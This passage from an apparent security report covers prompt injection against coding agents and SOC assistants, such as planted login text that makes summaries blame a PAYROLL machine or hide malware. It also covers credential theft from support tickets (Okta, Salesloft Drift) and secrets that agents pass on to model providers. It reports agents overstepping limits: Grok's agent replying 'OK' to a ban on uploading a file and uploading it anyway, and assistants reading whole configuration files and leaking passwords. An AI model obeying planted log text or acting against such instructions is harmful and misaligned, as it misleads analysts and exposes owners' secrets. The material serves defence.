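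Fu and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, though only with the error responses. Across ten kinds of attack, the success rate was 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. Requests to change file permissions always failed on both. When the researchers replaced the explicit commands with vaguer language about repairs, these requests succeeded in 46.7% of trials on Codex and 40.0% on Claude Code. Simakov's use of the word "apples" had worked in much the same way on Cursor.

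The study also helps explain why Shah's passive prompt worked when Tenet's warning about untrusted tool output had failed. Fu and colleagues first gave the agents a general warning that error messages and test results might contain unsafe instructions, but the attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. The rates fell to 6.0% and 11.3% when they instead used a policy that listed forbidden operations, such as reading secrets or changing permissions. A general warning relies on the model to identify hostile text, which a fake runbook is designed to prevent, whereas a ban on specific operations applies even if the model treats the text as genuine.

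The policy also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With it in place, Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of harmless tasks that needed similar operations, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%. Shah didn't measure how much useful work the passive prompt prevented. The loss should be small for an agent that only has to explain a failure, but a company that bought an agent to repair its systems overnight would lose the agent's main function.

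## Security alerts that mislead the AI reading them

An agent that can only explain what went wrong may still do harm if its explanation is false and somebody acts on it. This is a particular problem in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a company's systems for intruders. SOC analysts rely on a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the company and often raises more alerts about suspicious activity than the analysts can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes screening these alerts as filtering, ranking, linking related alerts and adding context. AI assistants now do some of this work. They summarise logs, suggest which alerts to close, and sometimes respond to alerts themselves, for instance by disconnecting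 a computer from the network.

Intruders supply much of the text that an AI assistant reads in security alerts, including the usernames they tried, their browser identifiers, the names of their files and the commands they ran. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a single web request can contain both an attack and an instruction to ignore it.

### A failed login from the wrong computer

Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, used three kinds of log to show that hidden instructions can mislead an AI assistant reading them. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* described the first two in September 2025. He put instructions in a browser identifier in one and in the username of a failed remote login in the other, and both times the assistant's summary gave a false network address for the attacker. He withheld the third example, which concerned Windows, until LevelBlue's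 *Scenario 3* in January 2026.

When a login fails, Windows logs the account name and domain the person typed, and the name and network address of the computer they used. Windows recorded all 120 characters Neaves entered in each typed field, and he didn't look for the upper limit. He had expected the fields to be too short for an instruction, because the documentation he found gave a limit of 20 characters.

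He then attempted a login with a username that began with "Administrator", followed by an instruction to name a different computer and address. In the domain field, he put an instruction not to mention the change. The event still had the real computer and address in their proper fields, but the assistant's summary named a machine called PAYROLL. It also omitted the planted text, giving the account as Administrator with no domain. The summary recommended checking whether anyone was supposed to use that account from that computer, so an analyst might investigate the payroll machine while the attacker carried on elsewhere.

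This attack doesn't need an exfiltration channel, because the harm comes from the false report. Blocking the assistant's outbound connections or removing its ability to run commands would have made no difference.

Neaves published one response per log entry, from models he didn't name, so his examples don't show how often the attack works. His system prompts were only two sentences long and didn't warn the models about text in logs. He told Microsoft about the long fields, but it decided they didn't need an immediate fix. Shorter fields would help a little, but an attacker could still use other kinds of log. A better fix would be for ordinary software to copy the computer's name and address from the event into the summary, so that the model wrote only the commentary.

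### How often summaries go wrong

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini on 48 combinations of attack, defence and task, with 120 malicious log entries in each. Forged notes from security staff were the best way to get an entry labelled benign, but text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict worked better on summaries. Without defences, 96% of the resulting summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. By the researchers' count, none of these summaries labelled the entry benign outright, so a monitor that looked only for that label would have missed them all.

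Marking each field as untrusted data reduced the success rate of this attack to 75%, and adding a keyword filter reduced it to 27%. The entries were synthetic, and the study covered only one fairly old model.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* adds retrieval to the test. Its assistant searched a store of logs for entries relevant to an analyst's question about break-in attempts, then summarised them. Text planted in a browser identifier was meant to make the summary list an attacker's email address as the incident contact. The project ran each of five small open models 50 times under each of nine conditions, 2,250 runs in total. The attack succeeded in 362 of them (16.1%), but the rate varied widely between conditions.

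| Planted text | 10 logs | 50 logs | 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain entry | 60.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One entry worded like a security event | 55.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Several copies | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |

Two of the zeros occurred because the search never retrieved the plain entry from 100 logs or the disguised entry from 50. In the other two cases, the models received the planted text in every run but didn't follow it.

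Oddly, the search always found the disguised entry among 100 logs but never among 50. Every retrieval rate the project discusses is 100%, 0% or close to 0%, which suggests that each condition reused the same set of logs. If so, the 250 runs in a condition provide much evidence about the models but amount to only one test of the search. The 16.1% average also depends on how many large and small batches the project chose to include.

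Small batches are still a concern because a small firm may have few logs, and an analyst who suspects a break-in will narrow the search to suspicious entries, which probably include the attacker's. Qwen 2.5 7B followed a single planted entry in every small-batch run. Phi-3 Mini followed planted entries much less often, averaging 2.4% across all conditions, but according to the project, a model may resist an attack because it is bad at following instructions in general.

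One summary by Mistral 7B presented the attacker's address as part of the SOC's own protocol. An analyst who followed it would tell the intruder about the investigation. If the company's software automatically emailed the contact named in a summary, the attacker could also use it to exfiltrate data.

### A forensic agent that found no threat

The same problem can affect the investigation after a break-in. Nakajima (2026), who works on incident response at the Japanese technology company NTT DATA, presented *The Dark Side of Autonomy* at Black Hat Asia. In the talk, Nakajima connected an agent through MCP to Velociraptor, which investigators use to collect evidence from computers and run commands on them.

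In the test, an attacker who already controlled a Windows computer created a scheduled task, which makes Windows start a program at set times, and planted instructions in the task's settings. Velociraptor's results reached the agent as structured data, so the attacker added punctuation that imitated the end of a data field, so that the model would treat the instructions as separate from the evidence. Nakajima also planted text in a web server's response, which the agent received when it looked up a suspicious connection.

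Depending on the instructions, the agent either reported no threat or flagged a genuine Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and made up reasons for doing so. It could also use Velociraptor to run the attacker's program, including on a second computer.

Nakajima measured only the attack that hid the threat. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate over 50 trials, with 800 trials in total.

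| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed request for a structured report | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The analyst's wording mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Nakajima credits the structured report's fixed format, which left the model little room to change its output, and recommends it as a defence. But the detailed request also told the model which signs of malicious activity to look for, and it included a sample answer that was marked suspicious and named update.exe, the same program name the attacker's task used in the demonstrations. The sample may have helped the models reach the right verdict, and a test with a neutral sample would show how much the format contributed.

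Pandey and Bhujang's results give another reason for caution, because they show that an answer in a fixed format can still be wrong. Forged staff notes got 15% of malicious entries labelled benign when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted, but 33% when software also forced the answer into a fixed set of labels. The software applied this restriction after the model had written its answer, whereas Nakajima put the format in the request.

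### Missed alerts, false leads and wrong responses

*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour at the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026, sorts the possible effects into suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls directed by the attacker. It also addresses a weakness in the other tests. A real SIEM may shorten or discard fields before a model sees them, so Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survived in a production system and tested whether text in each one could steer the agents. The published abstract gives no success rates.

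A suppressed alert is probably the most dangerous of these, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. In *The Weight of Evidence*, presented at the same conference, Wilson of Microsoft described altering one piece of evidence at a time for an agent that decided which alerts to close. Changing a single field could change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning still seemed sound. Wilson recommends that companies monitor silently closed alerts before they worry about false alarms.

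A false alert at least gets someone's attention. An analyst who opens the original event behind Neaves's summary will see that the login didn't come from the payroll computer. By then, though, the attacker has gained some time and could gain more by creating many false leads.

The best figures on using text to stop an AI's analysis come from a defence against attackers' own agents. The security company Tracebit placed short texts in decoy credentials to trigger safety refusals in any AI model that read them, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). Across 152 runs with five models, agents achieved at least one goal in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and none with it. An intruder could try the same on a SOC assistant by putting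 such text in a username. Tracebit didn't test an assistant whose instructions describe defensive work, and the results for one might be quite different. A refusal would be visible, so an analyst could read the log instead, unless the attacker had blocked the analysis of hundreds of alerts at once.

The consequences are more immediate if the agent can respond to an alert itself. Tenet's firewall-log attack ended with changes to a company's domain. An assistant that believed Neaves's planted text and could isolate computers might have taken the payroll machine offline. Darktrace's *When guardrails break* acknowledges that a badly chosen response can isolate the wrong machine or block a legitimate user, but argues that relying only on people would be too slow. Darktrace sells automated response, so it has an interest in that conclusion. One compromise would let the agent isolate a computer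 only after ordinary software confirms that the computer's name appeared in the right field of the original event.

Nakajima found that Velociraptor's "investigator" role was usually enough for forensic work and prevented the attacks that ran commands. The role didn't stop the agent from hiding the threat or blaming a harmless task, since both require only reading the evidence and writing a report.

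### Attempts by real attackers

Criminals have started writing text aimed at AI security tools, but there is little evidence that it works. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* cites a June 2025 report by the security company Check Point on malware containing instructions for AI tools to report that they had found no malware. It also describes phishing emails with large amounts of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One contained an entire romance novel, apparently to make an AI filter classify the email as harmless. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, an email security company, had observed "a few dozen" cases in a single week, but hadn't seen the trick succeed.

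These attempts targeted malware scanners and email filters. Nakajima cites a case closer to a SOC, in which the incident response company Sygnia manipulated the AI summaries that analysts see. The planted text was a comment in a PowerShell script that downloaded Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The comment instructed the model to leave the obvious signs of Mimikatz out of its summary.

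Nakajima doesn't say in the slides whether this happened in a test or a real intrusion. Whoever wrote the comment called it a "red team" exercise, meaning an attack that a company commissions to test its defences. That suggests a test, although a criminal could use the same label to make a model more cooperative. The case is therefore not proof that an intruder has ever fooled a SOC's assistant in this way.

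### What an analyst can catch

Having a person check the assistant's output, the usual answer to these problems, offers limited protection if that person reads only the summary. They can catch an error only if it conflicts with something they already know. Neaves's false summary was internally consistent, so an analyst had no reason to doubt it unless they knew that the payroll computer was switched off that day. The attacker's email address in *The blind sentinel* would be easier to spot, at least for someone who knows the company's own addresses.

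Nakajima recommends that a human reviewer use a checklist to see whether the response follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or strays outside the expected scope. These checks could catch an agent that had run an attacker's program, but a false report that the computer was clean would pass all three.

Analysts could catch many of these errors by reading the original records, but reading them all would take up most of the time the assistant saves. Emerging Evaluations Project warns that analysts under pressure can end up simply approving what the machine has written. Little research covers how to prevent this. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few experiments on how the presentation of a model's confidence affects analysts' decisions.

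Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict. The analyst could then check one or two fields instead of the whole log. If the cited evidence were a note from "security staff" inside a browser identifier, the forgery would be fairly obvious. For severe alerts, they also recommend treating the model's output only as advice.

None of this helps if the assistant closes an alert before anyone sees it. A SOC could require a person to open the original record before the assistant closes any alert that a conventional detection rule has rated severe. This would work better than reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, which would probably miss one suppressed intrusion among thousands. In the Sygnia case, a rule that recognised Mimikatz would have sent the script to an analyst regardless of what the summary left out.

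## Credentials left in support cases and the 2025 Salesloft Drift theft

Customers and staff leave working passwords and keys in support cases, so the cases can be dangerous even if nobody has planted anything in them. In August 2025, thieves copied support cases and other customer records from hundreds of companies and searched them for such secrets. They used stolen credentials and ordinary database queries, and did not hijack any AI agents. But companies now connect agents to the same kinds of records, and an agent can include a forgotten password in its answer to a simple question.

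### How secrets get into a ticket

People leave most of these secrets in tickets, logs and messages while trying to fix something. A customer whose connection fails may paste the whole command into the ticket, including the key. GitGuardian's *Secrets leaked outside the codebase* describes support staff pasting credentials into tickets to reproduce a bug, and engineers attaching logs that still contain login tokens. Secrets also end up in chat and internal wikis, such as when a developer posts a login so a colleague can start debugging immediately, or when a setup guide for new employees includes a real password.

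Programmers can scan their code for secrets with software before they share it, and colleagues usually review it too. A ticket is just a text box, and GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, considers it nearly impossible to stop people from pasting passwords into one. Once the problem is solved, nobody has much reason to reopen the ticket and delete the password. *Open-source secrets scanning tool Sift hunts credentials in Microsoft 365* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a penetration tester, who also makes a free scanner for such secrets, found thousands of credentials that had gone unnoticed in one client's Jira comments for five years.

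Customers may also send credentials unknowingly in browser recordings. When a website malfunctions for one customer, the support team may ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records what the browser sent and received. This can include the session token that the site gives the browser after a login, which the browser sends with every later request to keep the user logged in. Okta (2023), whose software handles logins for other companies, routinely asks customers for HAR files and acknowledges that attackers can use the tokens in them to impersonate users. A thief with a working token normally needs neither the password nor the code sent to the user's phone, because the site treats whoever sends the token as already logged in.

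### Okta's support files in 2023

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, reports that an intruder had access to files in the support system from 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total, between September 28 and October 17, 2023. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to take over Okta sessions at five customers.

The intruder got in through a service account, an account meant for software, that had permission to view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had ended up in that profile. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thinks the intruder most likely compromised the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

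The security company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, but Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Okta's investigators then missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days because they were checking the wrong log events. Opening a file from within a support case creates one type of event, but the intruder opened files from the system's Files tab, which creates another. The investigators found the right events only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address the intruder had used. A company that connects an agent to its support cases could miss downloads for the same reason if the agent's tools fetch files in a way that creates log events its investigators don't normally check.

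Okta revoked the tokens in the stolen files and began tying administrators' sessions to their network location. An administrator now has to log in again if the network changes, which should make a copied token much less useful to a thief elsewhere. Okta's closing statement also says it is changing how long the support system keeps data. Deleting old files is sensible, but removing the tokens before upload would have been more effective, because the intruder needed tokens that still worked, and these probably came from recent uploads.

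Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* reports the later discovery that the intruder had also downloaded a list of customers' names and email addresses.

Cloudflare was one of the five customers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five lessons learned from Okta's support site breach*, a Cloudflare employee had recently opened an Okta support ticket that included a session token. Two years later, thieves took secrets that customers had left in Cloudflare's support cases.

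### A chatbot's access to Salesforce

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. According to The Record, companies typically connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and often support cases. The connection relies on an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another on a company's behalf without the company's password.

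The thieves stole these tokens from Drift. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports Salesloft's explanation that intruders had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded material from several code repositories, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft hadn't yet explained how they entered either system.

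Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a group Google tracks as UNC6395 used the tokens to query the Salesforce data of one company after another between August 8 and at least August 18. The group counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and then retrieved records. It then searched the exported data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. Google's team believes the main purpose of the theft was to harvest credentials.

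Long-term AWS key identifiers all begin with the same four letters, so a simple text search finds them. Similarly, Simakov's description of a JSON web token let Cursor find one in a repository. Passwords have no standard form, but people often write the word "password" next to them. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to search their own records for the same clues.

The thieves used the Drift chatbot's token to query Salesforce directly, so they didn't need to fool the chatbot. The attack would have worked just as well if Drift had been a calendar or mailing-list tool. A guardrail classifier or a model that resists planted instructions would have made no difference.

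### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from its logs. The times are in UTC.

| Date in August 2025 | What the thieves did |
|---|---|
| 12 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and listed the types of record in it |
| 13 | Looked up the structure of a support case and ran a broad query on the cases |
| 14 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on queries |
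| 16 | Counted the support cases |
| 17, at 11:11:56 | Started a bulk export of the text of the cases |
| 17, at 11:15:18 | Finished the export |
| 17, at 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job to hide the theft |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days later. An alert about the export would probably have come too late, since the export took less than three and a half minutes. Cloudflare had a better chance of catching the attacker in the five days before the export, when the attacker was using a chatbot's account to examine how Cloudflare's support team works.

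Cloudflare now recommends accepting such credentials only from known internet addresses. This rule might have stopped the first login, but not if it allowed all addresses at Amazon's cloud service, where Drift also had systems. The thieves used one of Amazon's addresses for that login.

Cloudflare then had to find out which secrets the thieves had. It wrote programs to search the stolen text for known patterns and for strings that looked random enough to be keys. The programs found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put secrets in support cases, but some had pasted tokens into the free text fields.

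Cloudflare found the 104 tokens by looking for credentials it had issued itself, so those cases may also have contained database passwords or other companies' keys that customers had pasted in. Cloudflare therefore urged customers to replace any credential they had ever shared with its support team. The thieves took no attachments, so they didn't get any HAR files that customers had uploaded.

Some other companies also reported that their stolen support data included passwords, API keys and system configurations, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

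The thieves also appear to have tested secrets as they found them. On August 9, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they checked whether a Cloudflare customer's API token still worked, and it didn't. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer. The request was labeled as coming from TruffleHog, a free scanner that companies use to find their own leaked secrets and that Larsen and colleagues recommend to victims.

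### What the thieves did with the secrets

Later uses of the stolen secrets are harder to establish. In November 2025, intruders reached Salesforce data through Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports a claim by the criminal group ShinyHunters that it had broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. The claim is plausible because Gainsight had confirmed losing the contents of support cases in that theft, but it comes from the criminals. The article's figures for the Drift theft, about 760 Salesforce systems and 1.5 billion records, probably come from them too.

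Google's Larsen gave a more cautious count for the Gainsight attack, saying he knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. If ShinyHunters told the truth, secrets in one company's support cases helped the group reach the data of many others.

Attackers have continued to use the method. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes a series of campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026 in which attackers abused trusted connections to Salesforce and similar services. Some campaigns began with a phone call to trick an employee, and others with a break-in at a supplier.

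### How many tickets contain a secret

The main figures on this come from companies that sell secret scanners. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers incidents from 2025 and finds that 28% of leaks inside companies occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where a company that scans only its code would miss them. Another 68% occurred only in code, and 4% in both. GitGuardian suspects that many companies keep secrets out of their code by storing them in a vault, and that employees then copy them into chats and tickets.

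GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. The report's summary gives this as "13% more likely", but the gap is 13 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms. GitGuardian attributes the difference to people sharing powerful credentials during emergencies and to code reviews catching many critical leaks early.

These are shares of incidents and don't show how many tickets contain a secret. The latest figures on that appear to be from GitGuardian's 2025 report, which found credentials in 6.1% of Jira tickets and 2.4% of Slack channels. One channel can contain thousands of messages, so the rate per Slack message must be far lower. Both figures cover only workspaces GitGuardian analysed. Companies that let a scanner vendor examine their tickets may be unusually careless or unusually careful, so 6.1% is a rough guide for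 anyone else. Cloudflare's count of 104 tokens comes from a real theft, but it can't be converted to a rate because Cloudflare doesn't say how many cases it searched.

An old secret matters only if it still works. GitGuardian says many of the secrets it found in Jira still worked at the time, but it doesn't give a percentage. Better figures exist for public code. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets there that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), by Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, reports that 543,699 credentials in public code still worked in July 2026 and that half of them had been exposed for more than 784 days. The title exaggerates, because the count leaves out credentials that their owners revoked.

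Keys in private tickets might last even longer. GitGuardian emails programmers when it finds a secret they have just published, but usually nobody warns a customer about a key in an old support case. Session tokens are an exception, since most expire fairly soon.

### The same cases behind a search box

The Drift thieves had to learn how each company's Salesforce system was organised, export the cases and search the copies. If a company has built a retrieval index over the same cases, someone with access to its agent can skip these steps by asking it a question in plain words.

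The person asking may not even want a secret. A support engineer who asks how colleagues fixed an earlier Snowflake connection may get a customer's password along with the solution. If GitGuardian's 6.1% applied to this company and the agent retrieved five tickets at random, the chance that at least one contained a secret would be

1 − (1 − 0.061)⁵ ≈ 27%.

Retrieval isn't random, though. The chance of retrieving a credential is probably higher for questions about failed logins and connections, because people paste credentials into tickets about these problems.

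Someone looking for secrets could ask the agent for cases in which customers sent their login details. A random key has little meaning for an embedding model to capture, but the model can capture the meaning of the sentence around it. The search could therefore find "here's how to get into our test server" even if the customer never wrote "password" and the password itself follows no pattern. A planted instruction could make the agent run such a search for an outsider. Retrieval returns only a few passages per question, so it is less suited to copying everything, but a few questions about logins would attract much less attention than a bulk export.

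The agent's permissions determine what it can find. Some agents search with the permissions of the person asking. Others use a service account that can read every case, and the company relies on the agent's software to filter the results for each user. If that filter is missing or out of date, a salesperson could ask about a customer's contract and receive a support case that sales staff aren't allowed to open. This is a permission failure, which the company can fix by restricting the agent's access.

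Even an agent that respects every permission can reveal too much if the permissions are too broad. GitGuardian points out that wiki pages are searchable and often open to many employees by default. A password on such a page may go unnoticed for years because few people have a reason to read the page, but an agent can reveal the password the first time someone asks a related question.

In the support engineer's case, the agent broke no rule by retrieving the ticket, because the engineer is allowed to read it and needs it for the job. The mistake was keeping a working password in the ticket. Tighter permissions would mean fewer people could come across the password, but some support staff would still need access to the case.

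The Drift theft involved both broad permissions and secrets left in support cases. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors get in touch, which doesn't obviously require permission to export every support case. If the chatbot's token had allowed only what it needed, the thieves would probably have got none of the 104 API tokens. They would still have got customers' contact details and correspondence if the cases had contained no secrets, but no credentials to use elsewhere.

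Before connecting an agent, a company can search its old cases for secrets, as Cloudflare did after the theft, and remove what it finds. Copies may remain in exports, backups and the retrieval index, so the owner also needs to revoke each secret to make them useless. The company that holds the ticket often can't do this. Cloudflare could replace the 104 tokens because it had issued them, but if a customer had pasted a Snowflake password into the same case, Cloudflare could only have asked the customer to change it.

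## Credentials that agents read and pass on to model providers

An agent that reads a credential also copies it, often to places the credential's owner doesn't know about. Suppose an application can't reach its database and logs the address it tried. Such addresses often include a username and password. A developer then asks a coding agent why the application is down, and the agent calls a tool that returns the last 200 lines of the log.

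The tool output puts the password in the context, which the agent software sends to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The software resends the context at every step, so if the agent takes ten more steps, the password leaves the enterprise ten more times. The provider may keep some of those requests. The software also saves a transcript of the session on the developer's laptop, and perhaps some notes for later sessions.

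No attack has happened yet, but a password that was in one log file is now also in a transcript and possibly in another company's records, and deleting the log line doesn't remove those copies.

### Reading more than the task needs

In November 2026 NordLayer, a security company that sells monitoring, described a coding assistant that had read entire configuration files in ten sessions. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the assistant admitted leaking production passwords and HR tokens. During a routine code review, an assistant couldn't find its configuration file and collected all the computer's environment variables instead. These are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often store passwords in them to keep the passwords out of the code.

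The admission is weak evidence, because a model can write a convincing account of something it didn't do. A record of the files it opened would be better. Still, the behaviour is plausible, because printing a whole file takes one short command and an agent that is missing a setting has an obvious reason to look everywhere. But an agent reviewing code usually needs to know only that a database password exists. A tool that returned the names of settings and masked their values would have kept the passwords out of the context, as long as the agent had no other way to read them.

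Telling the assistant to stop would probably have helped less. Each session normally starts with a new context, so a warning given in one session is lost in the next unless someone saved it. Software can enforce a rule in every session, but the rule may have gaps. Knostic, another security vendor, cites a user's report that a coding agent's internal reminders contained values from .env files, where developers commonly keep passwords, despite rules denying access.

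xAI's Grok coding agent sent away far more than the files it needed. According to the July edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a researcher called Cereblab found that it uploaded the whole project to xAI almost immediately, along with the history kept by Git, the tool that records each version of the code. That history can include a password somebody committed by mistake and deleted years ago. When Cereblab told the agent never to upload a file, it replied "OK" and uploaded the bundle anyway. xAI has since added a privacy option and promised to delete the code it kept.

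### The copy in the settings file

Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a new command. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) explains that if the developer chooses to always allow the command, the software saves the command's exact text, including any password in it, to a hidden file.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found copies of these files in 103,617 public repositories. The files in about 2% of those repositories exposed a total of 2,539 secrets, including a database vendor's administrator key and the owner password of a medical-records database.

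Claude Code tries to prevent this by adding the file to a Git ignore list on the developer's own machine. The list doesn't travel with the project, so it doesn't protect copies on other computers. It also has no effect on a file somebody has already committed. The agent often helped publish the file. Claude had co-written the relevant commit in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets that Apiiro checked for this. Anthropic told Apiiro it was looking into ways to prevent the problem.

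Transcripts and memory files carry the same risk, and Apiiro found secrets in public copies of both. Encrypting part of a record may not make it safe to share. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) summarises research in which weaker models recovered keys and passwords from encrypted blocks of reasoning in public logs.

### What the provider keeps

How long a provider stores a prompt depends on the contract and the model. OpenAI can keep customer content in its abuse-detection logs, normally for up to 30 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026). Approved customers can instead have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI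 previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that businesses using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's strongest models, had to accept 30 days of retention.

Customers can't normally inspect a provider's servers to check such promises. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to test some of those promises from outside.

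### Nearly two million prompts with bait in them

Many developers reach models through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards each prompt to one of many companies hosting models. A prompt may also pass through resellers, and every company along the way can read it. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts into this market. According to the November 27 edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the prompts contained bait such as private web addresses, SSH passwords and AWS keys. The team sent each piece of bait only once, to a single provider. The AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, so the researchers could safely watch what a thief did with them.

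Thieves used these credentials. Dragos concluded that data from at least three hosting providers had been exposed, and someone had copied every request as it arrived at one of them. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that in the worst case, the thieves took about 200 keys in the second half of October, and that none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them.

The thieves tried some keys within hours. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, describes them searching the accounts' storage and AWS's password vaults. They also tried to switch on AI models and to add their own users, which would have let them back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key. They made tens of thousands of requests, which suggests they had automated most of the work.

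The prompts were bait, but the same servers were also handling real customers' requests. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves almost certainly copied those too. Some of those requests probably contained working credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a separate experiment in which researchers set up deliberately weak relays, which strangers then built into working routes to AI models. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions and 99 leaked credentials. People who send work through an unknown relay are probably less careful than most, so this rate may not apply to a company with a direct contract.

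### What the bait can prove

Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt or a copy. The researchers could look up which model they had requested and which provider they had chosen, but they couldn't determine from the secret alone who had read it or at which company along the route.

To narrow that down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and noted which routes led to someone using the bait. At one host, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Moore inferred that someone was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

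Somebody also opened the secret links from more than half the prompts sent to the models of a Chinese AI company, which Moore later named to Reuters as MiniMax. This included about two thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, which carries the Reuters report, notes that this happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, and not when other companies ran its models independently. Since the models were the same, the cause was something in MiniMax's service.

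MiniMax says an automated security system collected links from prompts and opened some to check for threats. It says it didn't keep full conversations and has stopped the practice. This could explain many of the opened links, which are weaker evidence of theft than a used AWS key. It doesn't obviously explain why one link appeared weeks later in a workplace chat, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. It also doesn't explain attempts to download private code named in the prompts. MiniMax addressed neither in its statement, and Moore's team couldn't establish who had made the download attempts.

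The experiment can't show that any provider is safe, because a thief might copy prompts and never use the bait, or might notice that the AWS accounts were empty and leave. It also gives no general leak rate, because the published accounts don't break down the prompts by provider. The overall figure of two hundred stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts understates the risk for customers of a host where someone copied everything, for whom a leak was close to certain.

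OpenRouter found no evidence of a breach in its own systems, but it removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses it uses to reach hosted models). Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three. But ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, citing OpenRouter's statement and BleepingComputer, names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita.

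Phala, Novita and Together AI may not be the three hosts where Dragos found signs of a break-in. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server, but Novita blamed a routing mistake that had sent some requests to MiniMax for more than five months. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts, which may have included text sent by the customers' agents.

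In Moore's summary, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". He advises running models on your own machines or, failing that, dealing directly with a major provider. The second option cuts out intermediaries, but the provider still receives every secret the agent reads.

### A logging tool that belongs to the attacker

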